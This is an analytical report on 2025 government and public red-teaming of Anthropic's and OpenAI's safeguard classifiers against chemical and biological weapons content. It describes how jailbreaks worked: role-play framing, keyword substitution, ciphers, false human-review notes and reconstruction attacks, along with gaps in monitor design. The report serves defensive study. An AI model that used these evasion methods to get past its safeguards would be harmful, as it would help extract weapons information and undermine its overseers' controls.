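# Role-play and keyword-substitution jailbreaks in government testing of AI safeguard classifiers

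## How safeguard classifiers work and who tests them

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add safeguard classifiers to their strongest models. These are separate models that score text for dangerous content and can block it. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, tested safeguards at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses is called red-teaming. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025.

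Role-play framing presents a forbidden request as part of a story, a character or an assumed situation. Keyword substitution replaces terms that a classifier would flag with harmless words that have been given a hidden meaning in the conversation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post on the results of a public contest from February 2025, names both types of attack. The companies' September accounts of the government testing describe a set of attacks that only partly overlaps with the contest's list. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't mention role-play or fiction, and its closest match to keyword substitution is a reference to ciphers and "character substitutions". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) names neither type. These accounts therefore don't support the claim that government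 testers broke the classifiers through role-play.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks flood the model with very long prompts, and others change only the style of the text, such as by using erratic capital letters. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works across most or all of a set of forbidden questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's attacks on company safeguards, Xander Davies contrasts this with a one-off case in which someone gets a model to produce something toxic. Anyone who has a universal jailbreak can keep using it to extract harmful and accurate information.

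The distinction matters most for chemical and biological weapons, because such a project takes many steps and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's web post, sets out for a model to lift a non-expert towards expert ability. The answers have to be reliable, since a novice cannot check them, cover the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way, and be specific enough to act on.

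Sharma and colleagues also offer a simplified model of the risk, in which a project consists of N sequential steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step is then 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and about 1 in 27,000 for twenty. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The result depends mostly on the independence assumption. If one strategy works on every question, a long project is hardly better protected than a short one.

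This is also why the strongest protection covers a narrow range of subjects. Davies reports that, on one model, UK AISI's attackers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the gap to deliberate investment by the companies, including in separate classifiers. Davies concedes that time to a successful attack is a rough measure, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise. A screenshot of a model producing something offensive is therefore poor evidence about the safeguards on weapons.

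### How Anthropic built the first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, named after the "constitution" of written rules that their training is based on. The rules describe in ordinary language which classes of content the system should allow and which it should block. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden. A classifier trained only on forbidden material could easily learn to treat chemistry itself as a warning sign, and Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed classes essential for limiting needless refusals.

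Anthropic generates training examples from the rules. A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, writes prompts for all the classes, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Developers don't have to collect real weapons queries by hand, and if a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

The developers then vary the examples, because training only on plain English would prepare a classifier only for attackers who write in plain English. They translate the examples into other languages, paraphrase them, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes applying several of these changes to one example. They also give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks,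 including long ones and ones that unfold over several turns. In the paper's experiments, more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust. The developers also add harmless material to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like.

Anthropic then trains two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it, because chatbot users expect words to appear at once. After each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system stops the answer.

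An ordinary text classifier gives one verdict on a finished text, so this design needs its own training method. Each training answer carries a single label, harmful or harmless, and the classifier has to predict that label from every opening stretch of the answer. The training loss sums the errors over all those stretches and adds a weighted term for predicting the next token, which acts as a stabiliser. The prediction at a given token blends two quantities:

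```
prediction = (1 − ω) × (score at this token) + ω × (highest score so far)
```

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Scoring each token separately keeps early learning stable. Using the highest score so far is closer to real use, where one high score in the middle of an answer permanently stops it, even if the rest would have been harmless.

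Even an accurate classifier score doesn't help if the surrounding software acts on it too late. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. It was actually caused by an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

The split between input and output classifiers is important for keyword substitution. An output classifier is a strong defence against many jailbreaks because a useful answer normally has to contain the dangerous information in readable form, however odd the prompt. Attackers can get round this through output obfuscation, which means getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when read alone. An output classifier that receives only the answer does not have the information needed to decode it. Sharma and colleagues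 anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded exchange, or that would make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. Much then depends on the input classifier, since a code agreed in the prompt may be the only visible sign of an attack. Later designs use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

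Sharma and colleagues measured each safeguard's contribution by replaying a sample of the paid attackers' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and about 14% against the model with its ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were probably low because attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that even an unprotected model no longer gave what the graders were looking for. In a separate automated test of an improved system, classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, although the developers had kept those kinds of jailbreak out of the training data. This is good evidence that the classifiers generalise beyond the attacks they were trained on, though a fixed set of prompts does not adapt to a defence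 as a determined person would.

### The threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which a request is blocked. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

In an invented example, a classifier gives every message a score between 0 and 1, and one day's traffic contains 100 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 harmless messages. With the threshold at 0.3, the system catches 95 of the attempts, misses 5 and wrongly blocks 500 harmless messages. With the threshold at 0.8, it wrongly blocks only 20 harmless messages but misses 30 attempts. The stricter 0.3 setting looks bad to users because harmless messages are so much more common than attacks that they make up 500 of the 595 messages blocked. The number of misses can also mislead, since 30 misses scattered over unrelated questions may matter less than 5 that share a strategy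 that works on everything.

Anthropic's prototype was set so strictly that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. It was a useful research target but too restrictive to use as a product. For the improved system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed at most 0.5% more refusals than an unguarded model on harmless multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the resulting system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a statistically insignificant increase. It also required 23.7% more computation.

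The wrongful refusal rates of 44% for the prototype and 0.38% for the improved system are not directly comparable, because the prototype's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the improved system's rules covered only chemical weapons. With the improved methods and the prototype's broader rules, the rate was about 1.74%. Comparing that figure with 44% is fairer and still shows a very large gain, although the researchers acknowledge that the paid attackers never attacked the improved system.

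### US CAISI and UK AISI

The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed agreements with both companies that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST.

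Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons. By then the institute had attacked prototype versions of Constitutional Classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues thank it for doing so.

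The companies took part in these tests voluntarily, and neither body was acting as a regulator. The companies gave the testers much more access than a real attacker could obtain. Both bodies tested Anthropic's classifiers. At OpenAI, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, while CAISI's joint work that summer concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short notes that refer readers to the company posts and describe no individual attack.

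Voluntary access can also lapse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites a Financial Times story. The US testing programme has grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reports more than 40 completed evaluations. CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its NIST page. It remains small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and it had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

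### Telling the attack families apart

Anthropic's contest results list role-play, keyword substitution, ciphers and prompt injection as separate strategies, and the differences between them affect which classifier's task is harder.

Role-play framing changes the setting of a request and can leave its vocabulary unchanged. If the model complies and writes the dangerous content in plain words, an output classifier can still evaluate those words. Keyword substitution replaces words with other ordinary words, so the result reads as normal prose about something innocent. A cipher also hides meaning, but it applies a rule to the characters, such as swapping letters or encoding the whole text, so the result usually looks strange. The "character substitutions" in Anthropic's September post are therefore only a near match for keyword substitution, because they alter the letters of a word rather than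 replace it with another word.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces that the model reassembles. The harm lies in the combination, so no piece needs a secret meaning. Prompt injection, as Anthropic uses the term, uses hidden instructions to trick a model into behaviour its designer did not intend. One example from the government tests was a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Like role-play, the note describes a situation that does not exist, but it involves no story or character, and Anthropic classifies it as prompt injection.

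Real attacks often combine these methods. An attacker can use a story as the pretext for a code, which can then hide the answer from the output classifier.

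## Role-play and keyword substitution in Anthropic's public tests

Before putting the first Constitutional Classifiers into a product, Anthropic tested them with a bug bounty for invited attackers, an automated test using synthetic prompts, and a week-long public contest. Only the contest produced a universal jailbreak.

| | Bug bounty | Synthetic test | Public contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
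| Effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | Automated | About 3,700 hours in one week |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten, on chemical weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

### The bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic ran this one through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. Using usage logs and participants' own reports,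 the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the work. The familiar figure of 3,000 hours is the low end of their estimate.

To grade the answers, the researchers had a helpful-only model answer each question several times and made a checklist of the details that recurred. Another model counted how many of those details an attacker's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

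None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest.

The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the case for the safeguards on its stronger models, partly concedes the point by acknowledging weaker protection against threats that need only a little guidance. The nine strongest reports are therefore worth taking seriously, provided their answers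 were useful.

Participants tried role-play, encodings, text inside images, prompt injection and questions that escalated over many turns. But the best-scoring reports relied mainly on harmless paraphrasing and on very long answers that gained points through their length. In most reports, participants replaced dangerous terms with milder words or vaguer categories to get past the input classifier. One prompt that named neither the poison nor its source produced an answer that scored 8 points out of 12, when helpful-only answers averaged 9.2. Sharma and colleagues judged that answer less useful for causing harm than its score suggested, and concluded that attackers had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but the published examples support it. They also show that a grading checklist can reward the right vocabulary in an answer to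 a different question.

### The synthetic test

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues built prompts from published jailbreaks, attacks their team had found, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. The remaining prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with roughly 14% for replayed bounty prompts, many of which had drifted too far from the original question. The filter probably explains much of this gap.

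With the classifiers in place, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Before grading, a model translated disguised answers back into plain English, so attacks were not marked as failures just because the grader couldn't decode them. An attack succeeded if its answer covered about a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer, a lower threshold than in the bounty. The output classifier can stop an answer partway through, so the researchers separately checked what a user would already have seen. In 117 attempts (1.17%), the text shown before the classifier stopped the answer was harmful.

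The 4.4% is an average over many kinds of attack, so it doesn't show the separate rates for role-play or keyword substitution. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single transformation worked on all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks. The contest was a harder test of this protection because people can revise an attack after each failure.

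### The contest of February 2025

The contest ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by classifiers for chemical-weapons content, and had to get detailed answers to eight questions, arranged as levels. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes an early interface bug that let people advance without a jailbreak. On 5 February Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

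Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the first full pass and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025). By the end of the contest, four entrants had passed every level. Anthropic judged that one, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the participant had fed parts of the answer into the last question and substantially changed the attack for some other questions. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

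Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, refers to a "bug bounty program" in which one universal jailbreak was found. That description fits the February contest, not the earlier bounty, in which none was found.

The safeguards report describes the 339 participants as the people who got past the classifiers on the first question. If so, the total leaves out anyone who failed at the first level, and the four winners were about 1.2% of those who had already succeeded once.

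Each winner needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Participants who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. The universal jailbreak was therefore a strategy that took work to adapt, rather than a fixed text that anyone could paste before any question.

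The answers also tended to be less detailed than those of an unguarded ("helpful-only") model. On the sixth question, passing answers averaged 6.0 points and helpful-only answers 9.6. Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher, but in its table the passing answers scored higher on the second question, averaging 4.8 points to 4.4. Anthropic acknowledges that participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed. The gap on the other questions may therefore partly reflect when they stopped trying.

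Anthropic listed four strategies among the most successful:

- ciphers and encodings, used to get round the output classifier
- role-play scenarios, often set up through system prompts
- replacing harmful keywords with harmless ones, such as "Soman", the name of a nerve agent, with "water"
- prompt injection

Participants in the bounty had already tried encodings, role-play and prompt injection. They also swapped words often, but apparently differently from the contest's example.

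### How role-play framing works

Role-play framing can disguise a dangerous request as research for a novel, or give the model a character whose job is to answer. This framing fits easily into system prompts because developers routinely use them to assign a model a role.

Role-play should mainly work against the guarded model's refusal training, because an answer in plain words is still visible to the output classifier. This is an inference from the design, since Anthropic published no test of role-play alone. The bounty gives it some indirect support, because none of the successful attacks used the well-known jailbreaks that work on unguarded models but leave the harmful intent explicit.

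Role-play may have done well in the contest because participants combined it with a cipher or a substitution. The fiction may also have lowered the classifiers' scores directly, since the classifiers are themselves language models and context can change how they score a passage. In the paper's chemical-weapons system, the input classifier is instructed to check the system prompt for harmful content, but also to interpret the conversation in light of that prompt. An attacker who writes the system prompt may be able to exploit the second instruction. Anthropic's results do not establish which explanation is right, and both could be.

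Sharma and colleagues anticipated the problem, warning in the same instructions that a harmful request may be disguised in "fictional roleplay". The classifiers evidently still missed some versions of this attack.

### How keyword substitution works

Keyword substitution hides dangerous content behind harmless words. The attacker first gets the model to treat a harmless word as a stand-in for a dangerous one, then asks the question in harmless terms. The model can answer in the same terms because its conversation includes the substitution. An output classifier that receives only the answer may score the text correctly as written but miss its meaning to the attacker.

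Anthropic later confirmed the underlying weakness, saying the first system was vulnerable partly because it evaluated prompts and answers separately when attacks linked the two. Substitution is therefore a more direct threat than role-play to a classifier that checks only outputs.

The input classifier does receive the agreement, so a substitution attack also has to get past it. Under the paper's instructions, that classifier should flag every attempt to teach a cipher or an invented language, whatever the content. The instructions are more lenient about ordinary words. The classifier should flag "obvious substitutions", such as a cake recipe that is plainly about a weapon, but not a recipe that doesn't seem suspicious. Some leniency is necessary because people often give words private meanings in project names, games and jokes. But it also leaves room for substitutions that are clear to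 the model without being obvious to the classifier. That is probably one reason the strategy worked, although Anthropic does not say so.

If an attacker replaces only the name of a chemical, the surrounding procedure may still look suspicious. Replacing more terms hides more, but the list of substitutions agreed with the model becomes longer and probably easier for the input classifier to detect.

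The bounty's word-swapping seems to have worked differently. In the published examples, the attacker had not set up a hidden meaning for the milder wording, so the model answered the milder question as written. That answer could score points on the checklist without giving the attacker what the original question asked for. In the contest example, "water" stood for a nerve agent, but it is not a milder or vaguer word for one. A literal reading would produce a useless answer, so the example makes sense only if the model interpreted "water" as the nerve agent. However, Anthropic's description is a single line, and some contest entries under that heading may have resembled the bounty's paraphrases.

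### What the contest cannot show

Anthropic did not publish a success rate for any of the four strategies or say which ones the winners used, and participants could combine them. The results show that role-play and keyword substitution contributed to successful attacks on these classifiers, but not which was more effective, whether either works alone, or whether either was responsible for the universal jailbreak.

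Anthropic points out that two features of the contest made the attackers' task easier. Participants quickly learned from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could attack a fixed target. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the system once it found a weakness.

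The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Most affected participants ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had stopped at the last level, so these errors probably had little effect on the main result.

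Other features of the contest may make the classifiers look stronger than they were. All four full passes came in the last two days, so a longer contest might well have produced more. Larger rewards might also have attracted more effort. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in a follow-up bounty on an updated version of the classifiers, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. According to the safeguards report, Anthropic's production classifiers are smaller than those in the contest and designed for fewer wrongful refusals, so they could be less robust.

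### Synthetic prompts and human attackers

The 4.4% from the synthetic test and the four full passes in the contest measure different things. The synthetic test counts how often one prepared prompt gets one harmful answer, whereas a person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one prompt tends to block similar ones, but people also learn from their failures. A persistent attacker can therefore have a high chance of eventually getting an answer even when the success rate per prompt is low.

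In the contest, 339 people passed the first question but only four passed the eighth, so getting all the answers was much harder than getting one. Nobody could have worked out either number from the synthetic result.

The synthetic test is still useful for comparing designs, because researchers can run the same prompts with and without a safeguard and repeat the test after every change. However, developers may improve their score only against its limited set of attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later paper on the next generation of classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn of such overfitting and call for regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests. In the contest, for example, a human team found within a week one strategy that elicited answers to all eight questions, although no single transformation in the synthetic test had elicited answers to all ten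 of its questions.

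## What the government testers found and what the companies fixed

The government testers had about a year and much more help than participants in the February contest, who had one week and an automatic grader. Anthropic gave both bodies several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and they later tested newer versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found weaknesses before and after the classifiers went into use.

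### Anthropic's five findings

Anthropic lists five findings and what it did about each. It doesn't say whether US CAISI or UK AISI made each one, and it gives almost no dates.

In one attack, testers added notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Some of these notes got harmful text past the early classifiers entirely, probably because the classifiers treated the false claim as reliable. Role-play framing could exploit the same weakness, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection. Anthropic says it has patched the weakness but doesn't say how broad the patch is. A classifier that disregards claims of human review may still be vulnerable to other false claims.

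Anthropic made the biggest change, restructuring its safeguard architecture, after testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that its standard detection missed them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, a news report on both September posts, attributes that decision to the severity of the jailbreak. Anthropic says it wanted to fix the underlying class of vulnerability, not just one exploit. It doesn't describe the new architecture, so it is unclear whether the restructuring was a step towards the exchange classifiers the company later adopted.

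Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, character substitutions and similar techniques, the finding that most resembles keyword substitution. Anthropic says it improved its detection systems, which can now recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That is a very strong claim, because attackers can always invent another encoding, and Anthropic publishes no test results to support it. The input classifier instructions in the Constitutional Classifiers paper already included flagging any attempt to teach a cipher, so either the testers attacked a version that predated those instructions or the instructions were not enough.

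More generally, the UK AI Security Institute says that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model can converse in a language or encoding that the monitor doesn't understand. A stronger classifier should therefore help against ciphers, but it may help less against keyword substitution, where every word is ordinary. Better cipher detection is thus only weak evidence of better protection against substitution.

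Other universal jailbreaks used obfuscation tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic gives the example of a reconstruction attack, in which testers broke harmful strings into pieces that looked harmless within a longer text. Anthropic responded with targeted improvements to its filters. The testers probably relied heavily on inside knowledge for attacks like this, since it is hard to tailor an attack to a defence without knowing how the defence works.

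Finally, the testers built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, and used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards and had no finished fix to report. An automated search could in principle refine a role-play scenario as easily as a cipher. The UK AI Security Institute later announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but the announcement did not link it to this earlier finding.

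Anthropic's list of five findings doesn't mention role-play. Anthropic presents these as examples, so the testers may still have tried role-play, with or without success. They may have had less use for a technique that works mainly against refusal training, because Anthropic also gave them unprotected models for developing attacks.

### The reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers a shorter, more intensive period of testing. UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

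The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. OpenAI describes two groups of problems in slightly more detail.

The first group consisted of configuration flaws, which let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier cannot fix such flaws, because the classifier may never receive the text. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful here. An evaluation of the classifier alone could have produced an excellent score without revealing the flaws.

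UK AISI also found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, partly by hand and partly with automated techniques. OpenAI used this set to improve the monitors and to measure their performance. It doesn't say whether it kept some of the attacks back for testing. If it didn't, the measured improvement would overstate the protection against new attacks.

OpenAI doesn't mention role-play or keyword substitution in its post, or describe the disguises that UK AISI used, so the post is even less informative than Anthropic's on this point. CAISI separately tested whether outsiders could hijack ChatGPT Agent and the computer it was using, which is a different problem from getting a model to reveal dangerous information.

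### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards the testers had to get past. The model is trained to refuse dangerous biological requests, and OpenAI runs two more models alongside it. The first is a fast classifier that identifies text about biology and passes it to the second, a slower reasoning model. The second model determines which category of biological threat the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

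In July 2025, OpenAI published two main measures for each tier: recall, the share of relevant material that the system catches, and precision, the share of flagged material that is relevant.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test material | Examples representing normal traffic | Hard cases labelled by biology experts |
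| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

On the hard cases, the reasoning monitor missed about 16 of every 100 dangerous examples, and about 35 of every 100 examples it flagged were not in the dangerous category. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to reduce the number of misses. The hard cases included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline questions that are easy to misjudge, so the monitor would probably do better on plainly worded requests. These results are a weaker guide to how it would perform against someone inventing new attacks.

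Multiplying the two recall figures also doesn't give a valid rate for the whole system, because they come from different kinds of test material and refusal training stops some requests by itself. The ChatGPT Agent model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time, without help from the monitor, on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates.

Keyword substitution could exploit the order of the two tiers, because the reasoning monitor examines only what the topic classifier passes on. If an attacker replaces enough biological terms with everyday words, the topic classifier may not recognise the text as biological, and the more capable model will never examine it. The recall of 0.960 does little to rule this out, since OpenAI measured it on examples resembling normal traffic, where few people hide the subject. However, the message that sets up the code may itself be recognisably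 biological. OpenAI published no test of substitution. The design suggests this weakness, but UK AISI is not known to have found it.

### The universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The early government tests of these safeguards used OpenAI's older o3 model and an earlier version of the defences. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that the testers had to get the model to answer. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system for further testing.

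OpenAI gave both CAISI and UK AISI early access for this work. It does not clearly say who found the seven attacks, but it then praises only UK AISI's investigations, and its September post describes the biological testing as UK AISI's. The seven attacks probably overlap with the dozen or more vulnerability reports in that post, which cover a longer period.

If the testers first found these attacks on o3, the attacks still worked after the model changed. That would suggest they exploited weaknesses the two systems shared, and it is a good reason to fix a safeguard even when the company is about to replace the model behind it.

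About three weeks after the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI reported the next results in its GPT-5 system card. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusal training without making the model less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting output, as it should in a layered defence. But one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

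Other universal attacks remained after seven were patched. The patches may still have made the next one harder to find, but we can't tell from the published monitor scores, because OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent and reprinted the July figures instead of retesting the models.

### The testers' access

Both companies gave the testers things that an ordinary attacker doesn't have. Each item makes a different part of the work easier.

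- Helpful-only models let testers separate two problems. They can first find a disguise that the model understands well enough to give a good answer, and then work on getting it past the safeguards. Testers can also compare the final answer with what an unguarded model would have given.
- Anthropic showed testers the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks everything above 0.5, and a rewording lowers the score of a prompt from 0.95 to 0.70. A normal user sees two blocked prompts. A tester with the scores knows that the rewording helped.
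- OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' chains of thought, the reasoning that they write out before a decision. This can reveal what made a prompt look suspicious, which a score cannot.
- Both companies shared details of the safeguards' design and the policies on what to block. Anthropic added a record of known vulnerabilities and specific prohibited requests.
- OpenAI switched off account bans and could disable individual safeguards, so UK AISI could fail repeatedly and test one part of the system at a time.

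Attacks found under these conditions may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI notes that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to discover, and the other GPT-5 tests give this objection some support. Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking the model and filed 46 reports. OpenAI considered three of them practically useful for weapons development, and the monitor would have blocked all three. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, people made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours on the model and found one possible way past the monitoring system, but it badly degraded the answers.

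None of these groups found a jailbreak like UK AISI's, which evaded every layer and left the model's abilities intact. UK AISI's access is one likely reason, but it also had months to learn the system and a team that does this work full-time, so the comparison doesn't show how much access mattered.

Access changes how quickly someone finds a flaw, but the flaw exists either way. Anthropic says that deeper access let its testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and that it could then use their findings to strengthen the safeguards. A tester may need classifier scores to develop a jailbreak, but someone who obtains the finished jailbreak may not need them to use it. If the jailbreak leaks, or a patient outsider finds it independently, the difficulty of finding it the first time offers much less protection.

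I find the reply more convincing on whether to give testers access, but the objection is a good reason to interpret their results with caution.

 The tests are good evidence that flaws existed and poor evidence of how soon a criminal would have found them.

### Late attacks and account bans

OpenAI says UK AISI believes the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, universal attacks that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker while they were developing an attack, and that the company would eventually ban the account.

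Some evidence supports this argument. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI ran two days of the red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process. All the active red-teamers ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts, so the process can catch persistent attackers. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of them tried to avoid detection, for example by spreading their attempts over several accounts. It lists this tactic among the threats it considered and says it has measures against repeat offenders, but gives no results for them.

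Bans are also less effective against someone who arrives with a working attack, because most flags come from the failed attempts made while developing it. To partly address this, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks the live system may have missed, and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. When it introduced these protections, Anthropic said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and would need to improve the system rapidly.

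The UK AI Security Institute's own publications suggest that some safeguards have improved. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak to break the second. The institute doesn't name the systems, so the comparison doesn't show that either company's repairs made the difference. It also measures expert effort, not the risk from a novice. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Davies, who leads this work, thinks developers are still a long way from solving the problem because attackers are becoming more sophisticated too.

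### Limits of the published accounts

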